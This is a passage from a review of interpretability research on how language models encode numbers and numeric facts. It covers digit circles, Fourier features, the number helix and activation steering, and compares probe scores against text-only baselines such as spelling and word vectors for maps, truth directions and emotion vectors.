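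However, linear probes could not recover the exact number. At every layer, fewer than half of their predictions fell within 1% of the true value. A 1% error on 5,678 is about 57, so a model that read numbers this way would rarely add them correctly. Small neural networks generally did no better than linear probes.

Probe accuracy also depends on where the numbers come from. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that linear probes on Mistral-7B predicted a number's log₂ with an R² above 0.998 on artificial examples in decimal and scientific notation, but with an R² of 0.51 on numbers in the text of research papers. One suggested reason is that numbers in real text play many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces.

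### Pushing a sum upwards

Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral-7B on sums of four-digit numbers. They scaled the probe's direction for the answer to length 1 and added twice this vector to the activations in six consecutive layers, at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. They counted any answer larger than the original as a success. The success rate peaked at 73%, when they steered layers 14 to 19. In one example, the answer to 2,936 + 3,519 changed from 6,455 to 12,515.

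Randomly scrambling the answer would also raise it some of the time, so the probe's success rate has to be compared with baselines. One baseline added a random vector, and a "null" baseline added a vector along the activation itself. The paper plots both without stating their rates, and describes the probe's lead over the null baseline as large. Pushing in the opposite direction lowered the answer about as reliably as the original push raised it.

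But the researchers could not make the model give a specific new answer. When they shifted the activation by exactly the amount that should make the probe output a particular number, the model kept giving its original answer. The direction influences how large the answer is, but that isn't enough for the model to write the right digits.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that the model adds digit by digit. Mistral-7B has one token per digit, and at each digit of a number a probe can read the value so far, such as 123 at the "3" of 1234. The researchers asked for 5,678 + 1,234 and copied in activations from a run with 9,999 in place of 5,678. Copying the activation at the last digit changed the answer to 6,913, which is 5,679 + 1,234. If the model had used the whole value readable at that token, 9,999, the answer would have been 11,233. Copying at the first digit gave 10,912, which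 is 9,678 + 1,234. Both times the model used only the copied digit, not the running value that the probe had found.

### The number 37 in four codes

Suppose that a model stores 37 with a little noise. Which wrong number it is most likely to produce depends on the code:

| Code | How it stores 37 | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 37 steps along one direction | 36, 38 |
| Logarithmic | log₂ 37 ≈ 5.21 steps along one direction | 36, 38 (but 3,600 or 3,800 for 3,700) |
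| Digit by digit | 3 and 7, each on its own circle of ten points | 27, 47, 36, 38 |
| Periodic | its position in cycles of several lengths | 27, 47 if only the long cycle is misread |

In a periodic code, a number a lies at an angle of 360° × a/T on a circle with period T. With T = 10, the number 37 lies at 252°, or (−0.31, −0.95), the same point as every other number ending in 7. With T = 100, it lies at 133.2°, or (−0.68, 0.73). The T = 10 circle gives the last digit exactly, so the T = 100 circle is needed only to separate 37 from other numbers ending in 7. The nearest of these, 27 and 47, are 36° away on either side.

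Representing digits on a circle tolerates far more noise than representing numbers on a line. Neighbouring numbers on a line from 0 to 99 are about 1% of the line's length apart, while neighbouring digits on a circle with period 10 are 31% of the diameter apart.

The digit code and the periodic code use the same circle for the units digit but represent the tens digit differently. The digit code puts the 3 of 30 and the 3 of 37 at the same point, while the periodic code's cycle of 100 moves gradually from 108° at 30 to 133.2° at 37.

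### Which errors models make

Language models' arithmetic errors look more like wrong digits than like noise in a value represented along a line. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024), Llama 3 8B added seven numbers at a time, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit.

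The model was also asked which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. It was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model compared numbers by their positions on a line, errors would be concentrated in the units, because 121 and 122 are much harder to tell apart than 121 and 171.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found the same pattern in other models. The error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers, 73% of Phi-2's, and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. By contrast, a GPT-2-XL trained from scratch only on addition developed no periodic code and was frequently off by one, as we would expect from a code for approximate size.

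Errors in the answer may be better evidence of how a model writes its result than of how it stores the numbers in the question. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J's most common wrong answers were 10 too low (46%) and 10 too high (28%). Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units digits required a carry, which is evidence against a failure to carry a 1. The researchers suspect a fault in the step that turns the sum into an output token.

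### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva looked for a digit code directly by training a probe for each digit that maps an activation to a point on a circle. They used the numbers up to 2,000 and held out 200 of them. The probes recovered every digit of a held-out number with an average accuracy of 91% in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. When they wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was typically no higher than 20%, although it was somewhat higher in base 5. Placing the whole number on one circle of 2,000 points worked less than 1% of the time.

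The way the models split text into tokens does not fully explain their preference for base 10. Mistral-7B has a token for each digit, but Llama 3 has a separate token for each number up to 999, so its tokens do not show that 37 and 47 end in the same digit.

Levy and Geva intervened at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, moving a number's activation to the opposite side of one digit's circle. This should change the digit by 5, turning 375 into 325 if the tens digit is the target. They then asked the model for the number plus 0. It gave the exact intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half of the answers were close to it. A linear intervention modelled on that of Zhu and colleagues, adjusted to aim at a specific number, succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The answer therefore depends partly on the digit circles and hardly at all on the line, but with an exact success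 rate of at most 15%, the model may also represent numbers in other ways. Levy and Geva accept this, and add that some information may have been passed on before layer 3.

### Addition with waves

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. They then recorded how much each layer raised the score of every possible answer from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, and one raised the scores of all even numbers. They split these score curves into waves, and the prominent short waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

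They then removed either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones from the outputs of the attention steps, the MLPs or both. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Outputs changed | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also changed as expected for a periodic code. Without the MLPs' long waves, the model tended to get the last digit right but miss the sum by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves from attention, it got the approximate size right but was off by up to 5. So the model uses the long waves for the rough size of the sum and the short ones for its last digit.

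The waves come from ordinary pre-training. GPT-2 small, trained on addition from random weights, reached only 54% accuracy. When the researchers gave it the pre-trained vectors for number tokens and kept them fixed during training, it reached 100% in all five runs.

### The number helix

A code can contain a line and circles together. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions, namely a itself and

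cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The line and one circle together form a helix, like the thread of a screw, and the researchers also call the version with four circles a helix. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100.

Addition is simple on a circle because it only requires adding angles. For 37 + 25 on the circle with period 10, 252° + 180° = 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. On the circle with period 100, 133.2° + 90° = 223.2°, the position of 62. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum at the last token, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers could not find the operation that combines the two angles, and the helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B than of the other two models.

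A line alone would not be precise enough for addition. The best line through GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 has an R² of 0.997, but its typical error is still about 1.6. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added pairs of numbers along this line, they got less than 20% of the sums right, while GPT-J got over 80%.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they replaced the activation at a with its fitted version and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer. They compared the helix with its circles alone and with a polynomial, a smooth curve that follows the size of the number but has no cycles built in. These are the largest effects at any layer of GPT-J:

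| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 |

For addition and subtraction, the cycles alone do almost as well as the cycles and the line together. For division the smooth curve does as well as the helix, and for multiplication almost as well. The model therefore seems to use different parts of the representation for different tasks. For division and multiplication, the activation's leading principal components do better than the helix, so neither the cycles nor the smooth curve captures everything the model uses.

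### Is magnitude compressed?

People estimating quantities tend to treat 10 and 20 as further apart than 110 and 120, as if they placed numbers on a logarithmic scale. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for this compression in six models. They took numbers up to 20 and numbers close to 100, 1,000 and so on, reduced their activations to one dimension, and estimated the factor β by which the gaps grow from one group to the next. β is 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where the gaps are equal.

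Along the first principal component, β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, close to a logarithmic scale or even more compressed. Partial least squares (PLS), which finds directions that vary together with a target, gave less compression when the target was the number itself. With PLS, β was between 1.15 and 4.65 in five models, still far from 10, and 14.87 in Mistral-7B.

Length is again an alternative explanation. Multiplying a number by ten adds one digit, so a model that represented only string length would appear to have a logarithmic scale. A control experiment used random strings of letters of matching lengths. In Pythia-2.8B, β was 0.53 for letters and 0.54 for numbers, and the letter strings were ordered nearly as well. But the main axis accounted for more of the variation among numbers than among letters in all six models, so length probably doesn't fully explain the scale.

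*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) separates the two explanations more directly. Differences in log-magnitude accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in how far apart the models place two numbers, while differences in the number of digits accounted for 8% to 15%. A logarithmic scale is also compatible with the straight line Kantamneni and Tegmark found between 0 and 99, because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight except where the numbers are small.

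### Do the codes coexist?

The studies agree more than their titles suggest, because a linear probe can read approximate size from an activation that also encodes exact digits on circles, and low-frequency waves can add up to something close to a line. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) compared several types of probe across all layers of six models from three families. Probes that assume numbers are encoded as waves recovered input numbers most accurately. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes did poorly at recovering the model's answers to three-digit problems, but other types did well in the deeper layers.

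Decoding numbers accurately from a model's activations doesn't show which code the model calculates with, and that code seems to differ between models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma4-12B-it on addition and subtraction problems given as text or as images. Using distributed alignment search, they found a 22-dimensional subspace. Swapping its contents between two problems swapped the answers in 69% to 86% of cases. Swapping only the 11 directions that best matched waves preserved 23% of the effect in Gemma but 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

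Juan and colleagues conclude that newer multimodal models spread the number over more directions. Tokenisation may also contribute. Gemma outputs answers one digit at a time, while Llama has a token for each number up to 999. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokeniser determines whether periodic structure emerges.

Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the subspace might hold only the next digit rather than the whole number. To check, Juan and colleagues removed the nine directions that distinguish the ten digits in the output. The other 13 had almost no effect on the next digit. But when two answers shared their first digit, swapping these 13 directions changed the second digit to the intended one in 77.6% of cases. Gemma had therefore computed the second digit before writing the first.

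### Directions for birth years and populations

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied six numeric attributes that a model has to recall: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each attribute, they asked Llama-2 and other models about 1,000 well-known people or places and saved the activation at the last token of the name, about a third of the way through the layers. They then trained probes to predict the model's own answer, right or wrong, from that activation. Their probes therefore tested what a model will state, while Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places and death years tested whether activations match the facts.

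They found the directions with PLS. If the rows of X are the activations and y lists the answers, with the mean subtracted from both, the first direction is

w = Xᵀy,

which is the sum of the activations, each weighted by how far its answer lies above or below the average. If y had only two values in equal numbers, w would point along the difference in means. After removing what the first direction explains, the method repeats the step to find the next.

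In Llama-2-13B, seven such directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. The R² was at least 0.79 for the other attributes except elevation, where it was 0.43. Probes trained on shuffled answers failed. In all the models, two to six directions were enough to reach 95% of the best score. Reaching that level with principal components, which are computed without using the answers, took many more dimensions.

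### Changing Karl Popper's birth year

To test whether the models use these directions, Heinzerling and Inui added multiples of a single direction to the activations around a name, in five neighbouring layers. Llama-2-13B normally gives Karl Popper's birth year correctly as 1902. Adding different multiples of the fifth birth-year direction moved its answer from 1880 through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012. The effect of the first direction, which PLS ranks highest, was less orderly. Increasingly negative multiples moved the answer back to 1882, then to 1619, then forward to 1888.

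Across 100 people whose data was not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the stated birth year averaged 0.84. Rank correlation can be high even when the model's answers jump sharply. For the German town of Zittau, the model's unedited answer was a population of 40,000. Pushing upwards changed the answer to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world, yet the rank correlation was 0.98. The model seems to switch between familiar figures instead of moving smoothly along a scale.

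The side effects were also large. Pushing along the birth-year direction shifted the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Part of this is reasonable, since someone born 50 years later would normally die later, but side effects were common across all pairs of attributes. In Llama-2-13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the targeted attribute and 0.58 for the others. In the 7B model, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53, so a direction found for one attribute moved the others almost as consistently as the attribute itself.

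Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model has a shared subspace for small and large values in general, which it converts into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. They suggest that the larger model also has more specific directions. If so, part of the apparent population direction in the 7B model only makes the answer a bigger number. A direction that changed Popper's birth year but not an unrelated quantity would be better evidence that the model represents birth years separately.

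### Comparing two things

A model that represents the lengths of two rivers on a common scale may or may not use those lengths to decide which river is longer. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) checks this by asking a model to compare two things and to give the value for each, on ten attributes from the database Wikidata. If a model gives the Danube's length as 2,850 km and the Rhine's as 1,230 km but picks the Rhine as longer, it did not base its choice on those lengths.

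*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) uses a logistic regression to predict a model's choices from the values being compared and from possible shortcuts: the order of the two names, how often each appears in the training text, and related attributes, such as population when the question is about area. The same shortcuts could mislead a probe. Large cities appear in text more often than small ones, so a direction fitted to population may partly track how often a city's name appears.

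Even when both numbers are in the prompt, a model may not compare them on a single scale. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies quantities such as 900 metres and 2 kilometres, and finds that the choice depends mainly on the difference between the bare numbers and the difference in scale between the units. This suggests that models combine two separate cues, which conflict in this example, instead of first converting both lengths to metres.

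Heinzerling and Inui measured only changes in the stated year. They did not test whether two people's positions along a birth-year direction determine the model's answer when it compares their recalled birth years. A direct test would move Popper's representation along that direction and then ask the model whether he or Albert Einstein was born earlier.

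## How much text statistics alone can predict

Counting digits predicts the logarithm of a number almost perfectly, and a classifier on short word sequences identifies the sentiment of film reviews nearly as well as the sentiment neuron. Neither method uses a model's activations. Similar baselines exist for truth, places, dates and emotions, and in 2026 Garg and Barenholtz used them to reanalyse several probing studies. Garg and Barenholtz disagree about Llama-2's map of the world, mainly because one compares it with the spelling of names and the other with word associations.

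### Random labels as a control

An older worry was that a probe might memorise its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe had to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

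A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on the real tags could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first.

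*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random tags measures only the probe. A random tag depends only on the word it is assigned to, and activations encode that word, so some of the accuracy may come from the activations. The paper's own method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method tested, although its other experiments suggested the opposite.

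Researchers still use control tasks, including to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed probes trained on the shuffled labels, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

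Training on random labels can't reveal a cue in the text, such as "Iowa" in "Iowa's Dallas County". Detecting such cues requires a second predictor trained on the same names and correct labels, but without activations.

### Maps from newspapers

Text contains a good deal of geographical information even when it isn't about geography. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) applied latent semantic analysis to samples of three American newspapers, each 3 to 5 million words long. This method gives two cities similar vectors if they appear in similar contexts, even if they never share a paragraph. They computed the similarity between every pair of 50 large American cities, then arranged the cities on a plane so that dissimilar ones lay further apart. The correlation between this arrangement and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the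 *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) notes that the text did not reveal which axis of these maps ran north to south, or which end was north. The method uses only pairwise similarities, and a mirror image of a map has all the same distances. A probe trained on coordinates gets its orientation and scale from the labels, so a correctly oriented probe map is not evidence that the model encodes which way is north.

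*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared language models with static embeddings by predicting the coordinates of 3,527 cities from word2vec vectors and from the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Training a linear probe on the real coordinates instead of shuffled ones reduced the error by 50% for word2vec, 36% for GPT-2 and 56% for the larger BERT. With small neural networks as probes, word2vec had the largest reduction, at 67%. The average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 km, which is accurate enough to find the right continent but not much more.

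Barenholtz writes that Gurnee and Tegmark objected that this work covered only a few hundred cities and small models. It covered more cities than that, but its models were much smaller than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static embeddings on their own lists of names, so their paper left open how much of Llama-2's higher scores could be explained by word statistics.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

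Garg proposes to place every probe score between two reference points. Let T be the target, such as a latitude, and I the full input the model receives. Let O be some restricted information about the input, which the researcher has to specify in advance. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),
ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target once O is known, and E averages it over the inputs. The floor is the best R² possible from O alone, and the ceiling is the best R² possible from the full input. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. In the earlier example of Lille, Marseille, Lodwar and Nairobi, predicting from the country alone leaves a total squared error of 40 out of 2,156. If O is the country, the floor is therefore 0.98 and the headroom is at most 0.02.

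The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg shows why the ceiling matters, using small transformers that estimate an effect from several studies. To weight the studies properly, a model has to infer how much their true effects differ, which the input does not state. Noisier studies provide less information about these differences, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 when the studies were noisier, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The R² of a probe for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share of the range between the floor and the ceiling that it recovered went from 78% to 82%. The drop in R² is therefore not evidence that the model represented the total weight less well.

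For the Llama-2 probes, O is the spelling of a name, represented by counts of its fragments of two to four characters. A name that ends in "-shire", for instance, is probably English. Garg fitted three kinds of regression to these counts, using the same training names as the original probes, and kept the one that did best on a validation set. On world places it reached an R² of 0.61. The 70B model's probe scored 0.91. With a ceiling of 1, the share of the headroom is

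(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.30 / 0.39 ≈ 0.77.

Garg could not estimate the real ceiling, because locating a place from its name takes knowledge that the labelled examples don't supply. Setting it to 1 can only lower a positive U. On the other hand, a better text predictor would raise the floor, and a floor that is too low makes U too high. The percentages are therefore approximate:

| Dataset | Spelling floor (R²) | Headroom recovered, 7B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
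|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

The New York probes do not clearly outperform spelling alone. The 95% confidence interval for the spelling floor is 0.29 to 0.37. The 70B model's score of 0.36 falls within it, and the 7B model's 0.22 falls below it. (A probe can score below the floor if the activation at the last token has lost some of the spelling.) Many New York names contain a borough or a number, so the probes may have detected these instead of a map of the city, and larger models might be better at using such cues. Reliance on these cues would be consistent with the block holdout, in which a probe learned almost nothing about one borough from the other four.

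Text statistics alone predict the dates of headlines fairly well because the wording often indicates when a headline was written. The headline about "socially distanced" pilgrims, for example, is very unlikely to be from 2012. Text statistics do poorly on songs, films and books, possibly because the train-test split keeps all of a creator's works on the same side, so a text predictor can't apply what it learned from some of a singer's titles to the others.

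The same formula works with accuracy in place of R². On the IMDB reviews, the sentiment neuron scored 92.30% and the classifier on word sequences 91.87%, so the neuron recovers (92.30 − 91.87)/(100 − 91.87), or about 5% of the headroom. The network may still compute sentiment from context, but film reviews are a poor test of this because their vocabulary is usually enough to predict the sentiment.

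### Wording and truth

Garg found that for most of the true/false datasets, wording alone is almost no help in telling true statements from false ones. A classifier trained on words, word pairs and character fragments correctly labeled 46% of the city statements and 53% of the company statements, where guessing gives 50%. The number comparisons are the exception, since the classifier correctly labeled 99% of the "larger than" statements and 97% of the "smaller than" statements.

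The difference comes from how the words combine. In a "larger than" statement, each number word is evidence by itself. "Than fifty" makes the statement more likely to be true, because most numbers in the dataset are larger than fifty-something, and "than ninety" makes it more likely to be false. A linear classifier only has to add up this evidence.

A classifier that only adds up a weight for each name cannot reliably tell whether a statement puts a city in the right country. Suppose it gives Hanoi, Warsaw, Vietnam and Poland the weights a, b, c and d, and labels a statement true if the weights of its two names add up to more than zero. Accepting "Hanoi is in Vietnam" and "Warsaw is in Poland" requires a + c > 0 and b + d > 0, so the four weights must add up to more than zero. Rejecting "Hanoi is in Poland" and "Warsaw is in Vietnam" requires a + d < 0 and b + c < 0, so the same four weights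 must also add up to less than zero, which is impossible.

Garg also trained the text classifier on some datasets and tested it unchanged on others, as Marks and Tegmark had done with their probes. The table compares its accuracy with that of their difference-in-means probes on Llama-2:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
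| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the probes work almost perfectly where the wording is no help. By Garg's formula, the 0.97 in the first row recovers 94% of the headroom. So a probe trained on both kinds of comparison and tested on translations provides some of the best evidence for a truth direction, although a probe's score on the comparisons themselves proves almost nothing.

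In the last two rows a cue reverses, so a classifier that learned to associate "than fifty" with true statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The 13B probe does nearly as badly, with an accuracy of 0.07, so it probably also learned which number was bigger. Garg does not compute a share of the headroom for these rows, since a floor far below chance has no sensible interpretation.

This baseline does not rule out the possibility that a model represents only that "Hanoi" and "Vietnam" often occur together. Garg's classifier could not have learned that, because it was trained only on the labelled statements. A fairer test of this explanation would use a baseline that counts how often the two names appear together in a large corpus. The transfer from comparisons is harder to explain by association, because "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" and its false reversal contain the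 same words.

### Word associations as the baseline

Barenholtz used a baseline that does draw on a large corpus. He averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of ridge probe that Gurnee and Tegmark used, on their lists of world places and historical figures. Across three sets of embeddings (GloVe, word2vec and fastText), R² ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 for places and from 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

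To see which associations might make this prediction possible, he looked for words whose GloVe vectors are most similar to those of place names at one end of the map. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and western ones to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places were closer to "dengue" and "madagascar". A weighted sum of such similarities roughly locates a place, even though none of these words is a coordinate.

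Averaged word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore added Wikipedia2Vec, a method that gives every Wikipedia article its own vector. Training adjusts this vector to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. The vectors cover 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the table compares all methods on those items only:

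| Probe input | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
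| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For years of death, the R² of the article vectors is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. For places, Barenholtz's description of them as matching Pythia-2.8B is true only of R². Their median error is twice Pythia's, which is 1,192 km. The gap doesn't show up in R² because R² is based on squared errors, which give a few very bad predictions a lot of weight. For example, four errors of 10° have the same sum of squares as three errors of 0° and one of 20°, but the median error is 10° in the first case and 0° in the second.

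Llama-2's lead over the word vectors comes from the processing in its layers. Averaging its input embeddings over all the tokens of a name gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the word vectors. The greater length of Llama-2's activations doesn't explain the lead, since 300 principal components of an activation did almost as well as all 4,096 numbers.

### Knowing only the country

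Barenholtz then tested a predictor that uses only the country a place is in. Predicting the average coordinates of the country's training places gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any probe's. Most countries are small compared with the world, so only 3% to 4% of the variation is within countries. For historical figures, using only the century gives an R² of almost exactly 1. A probe can therefore have a very high R² even if it cannot correctly order two cities in the same country.

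To measure this order separately, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and from the true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. A predictor that uses only the country scores 0. The correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe and 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2-7B. Within centuries, no method put historical figures in a meaningful order, and Llama-2's correlation was 0.12. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the place's country raised the R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93. He concludes that Llama-2 is better mostly at assigning places to the right country and people to the right century, which richer word associations could also explain.

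Another of his experiments gives more support to the map. He removed everything from Llama-2's activations that could be predicted linearly from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. Its overall R² was close to zero, as expected, but its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, much higher than the original probe's. The original probe had mostly separated countries, where most of the variance is, and had made poor use of finer information that was already in the activations.

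Some of this finer information overlaps with the static embeddings. Removing that part as well lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance hardly changed them. A single direction therefore puts places roughly in order within countries, using information that neither the country nor GloVe provides. We would expect this if the model had a map, but the correlations pool all countries. Large countries can contribute more variation, so features for American states could explain part of the result.

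### Leaving out continents

Every method failed when a whole continent was missing from the training data. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had done much better with missing countries, but a missing country usually has neighbours in the training data.

The continent test may be too hard to show whether Llama-2 has a map. A probe trained without the Americas must extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training range, and on Llama-2 its median error there was 153°. If the model's map is curved, as the co-occurrence theory predicts, a linear probe fitted to one region could fail badly in another even if the map is accurate.

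For historical figures, Barenholtz left out each of five periods in turn. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. The article vectors, which had matched Llama-2 on a random split, scored lowest, at −0.27. The language models' timeline therefore extends to unseen periods somewhat better than the static vectors' does, but still poorly.

### Emotion and pain

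The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from stories written under instructions not to name the emotion. Barenholtz tested whether this ban rules out an explanation based on vocabulary. The original stories are not public, so he used 709 stories, covering 12 emotions, that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written from the same instructions. Difference-in-means directions on averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the others on new topics with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They picked the right emotion out of 12 in 41% to 51% of cases, compared with 8% for guessing.

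The static vector for the emotion word alone, without any stories, reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. A story about grief tends to contain words that often appear near "grief", whether or not it uses that word. Barenholtz found the same in Reddit comments, where deleting every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01.

He also repeated the tests for a "pain axis", which Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported in 25 open-weight models in September 2026. Their test sentences describe either painful situations or control situations, such as frightening ones, and each ends with "I feel:". Averaged word vectors separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models and at most 0.73 for keyword counts. The vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which every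 language model could do.

The first version of the pain study argued that pain is distinct from fear because their directions had a cosine of only about 0.12. But the pain direction was the average for pain minus the average for the controls, which included fear, so the subtraction removed much of the overlap. Using neutral sentences as the controls instead raised the cosine to 0.58. GloVe shows a similar increase, from 0.05 to 0.61, so this pattern depends on how the direction is built and does not require a representation of pain.

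Averaged vectors cannot reproduce the results of tests that barely change the wording, such as the one that changes only the dose of Tylenol. Barenholtz thinks those tests and the steering experiments are more likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

### Two readings of the same map

Garg counts the world map among the claims that text cannot explain, while Barenholtz argues that the same probe scores don't distinguish a map from word associations. Their first baselines have similar scores, 0.61 for spelling and 0.50 to 0.59 for averaged word vectors, so they disagree about what a baseline may contain. Garg's spelling predictor uses only the training names and their coordinates, so Garg credits the model with anything it learned about Nairobi from other text. Barenholtz includes in the baseline whatever an ordinary corpus associates with Nairobi, and would count only structure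 beyond those associations as evidence of a map.

Putting Barenholtz's article vectors into Garg's formula shows how much the result depends on this choice. For latitude, the floor is 0.79 and the ceiling is 1, so Llama-2-7B's score of 0.89 covers about half of the range between them. For years of death, the floor is 0.80, and the model's score of 0.82 covers a tenth of the range. Garg and Barenholtz can both be right, because Garg tests whether the model knows where places are and Barenholtz tests whether that knowledge requires more than fixed associations.

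There are good objections to the comparison with the stricter baseline. Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the article vectors' error, so its predictions are much more precise even where the R² values are close. The identity of each place is also built into the article vectors, whereas Llama-2 has to work out from a few tokens which place or person a name refers to. The article vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. Barenholtz accepts these points and presents the article vectors as proof that fixed associations can support such scores, not as a fair competitor. However, his baselines probably understate what word associations can do, because averaging ignores word order. He tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B.

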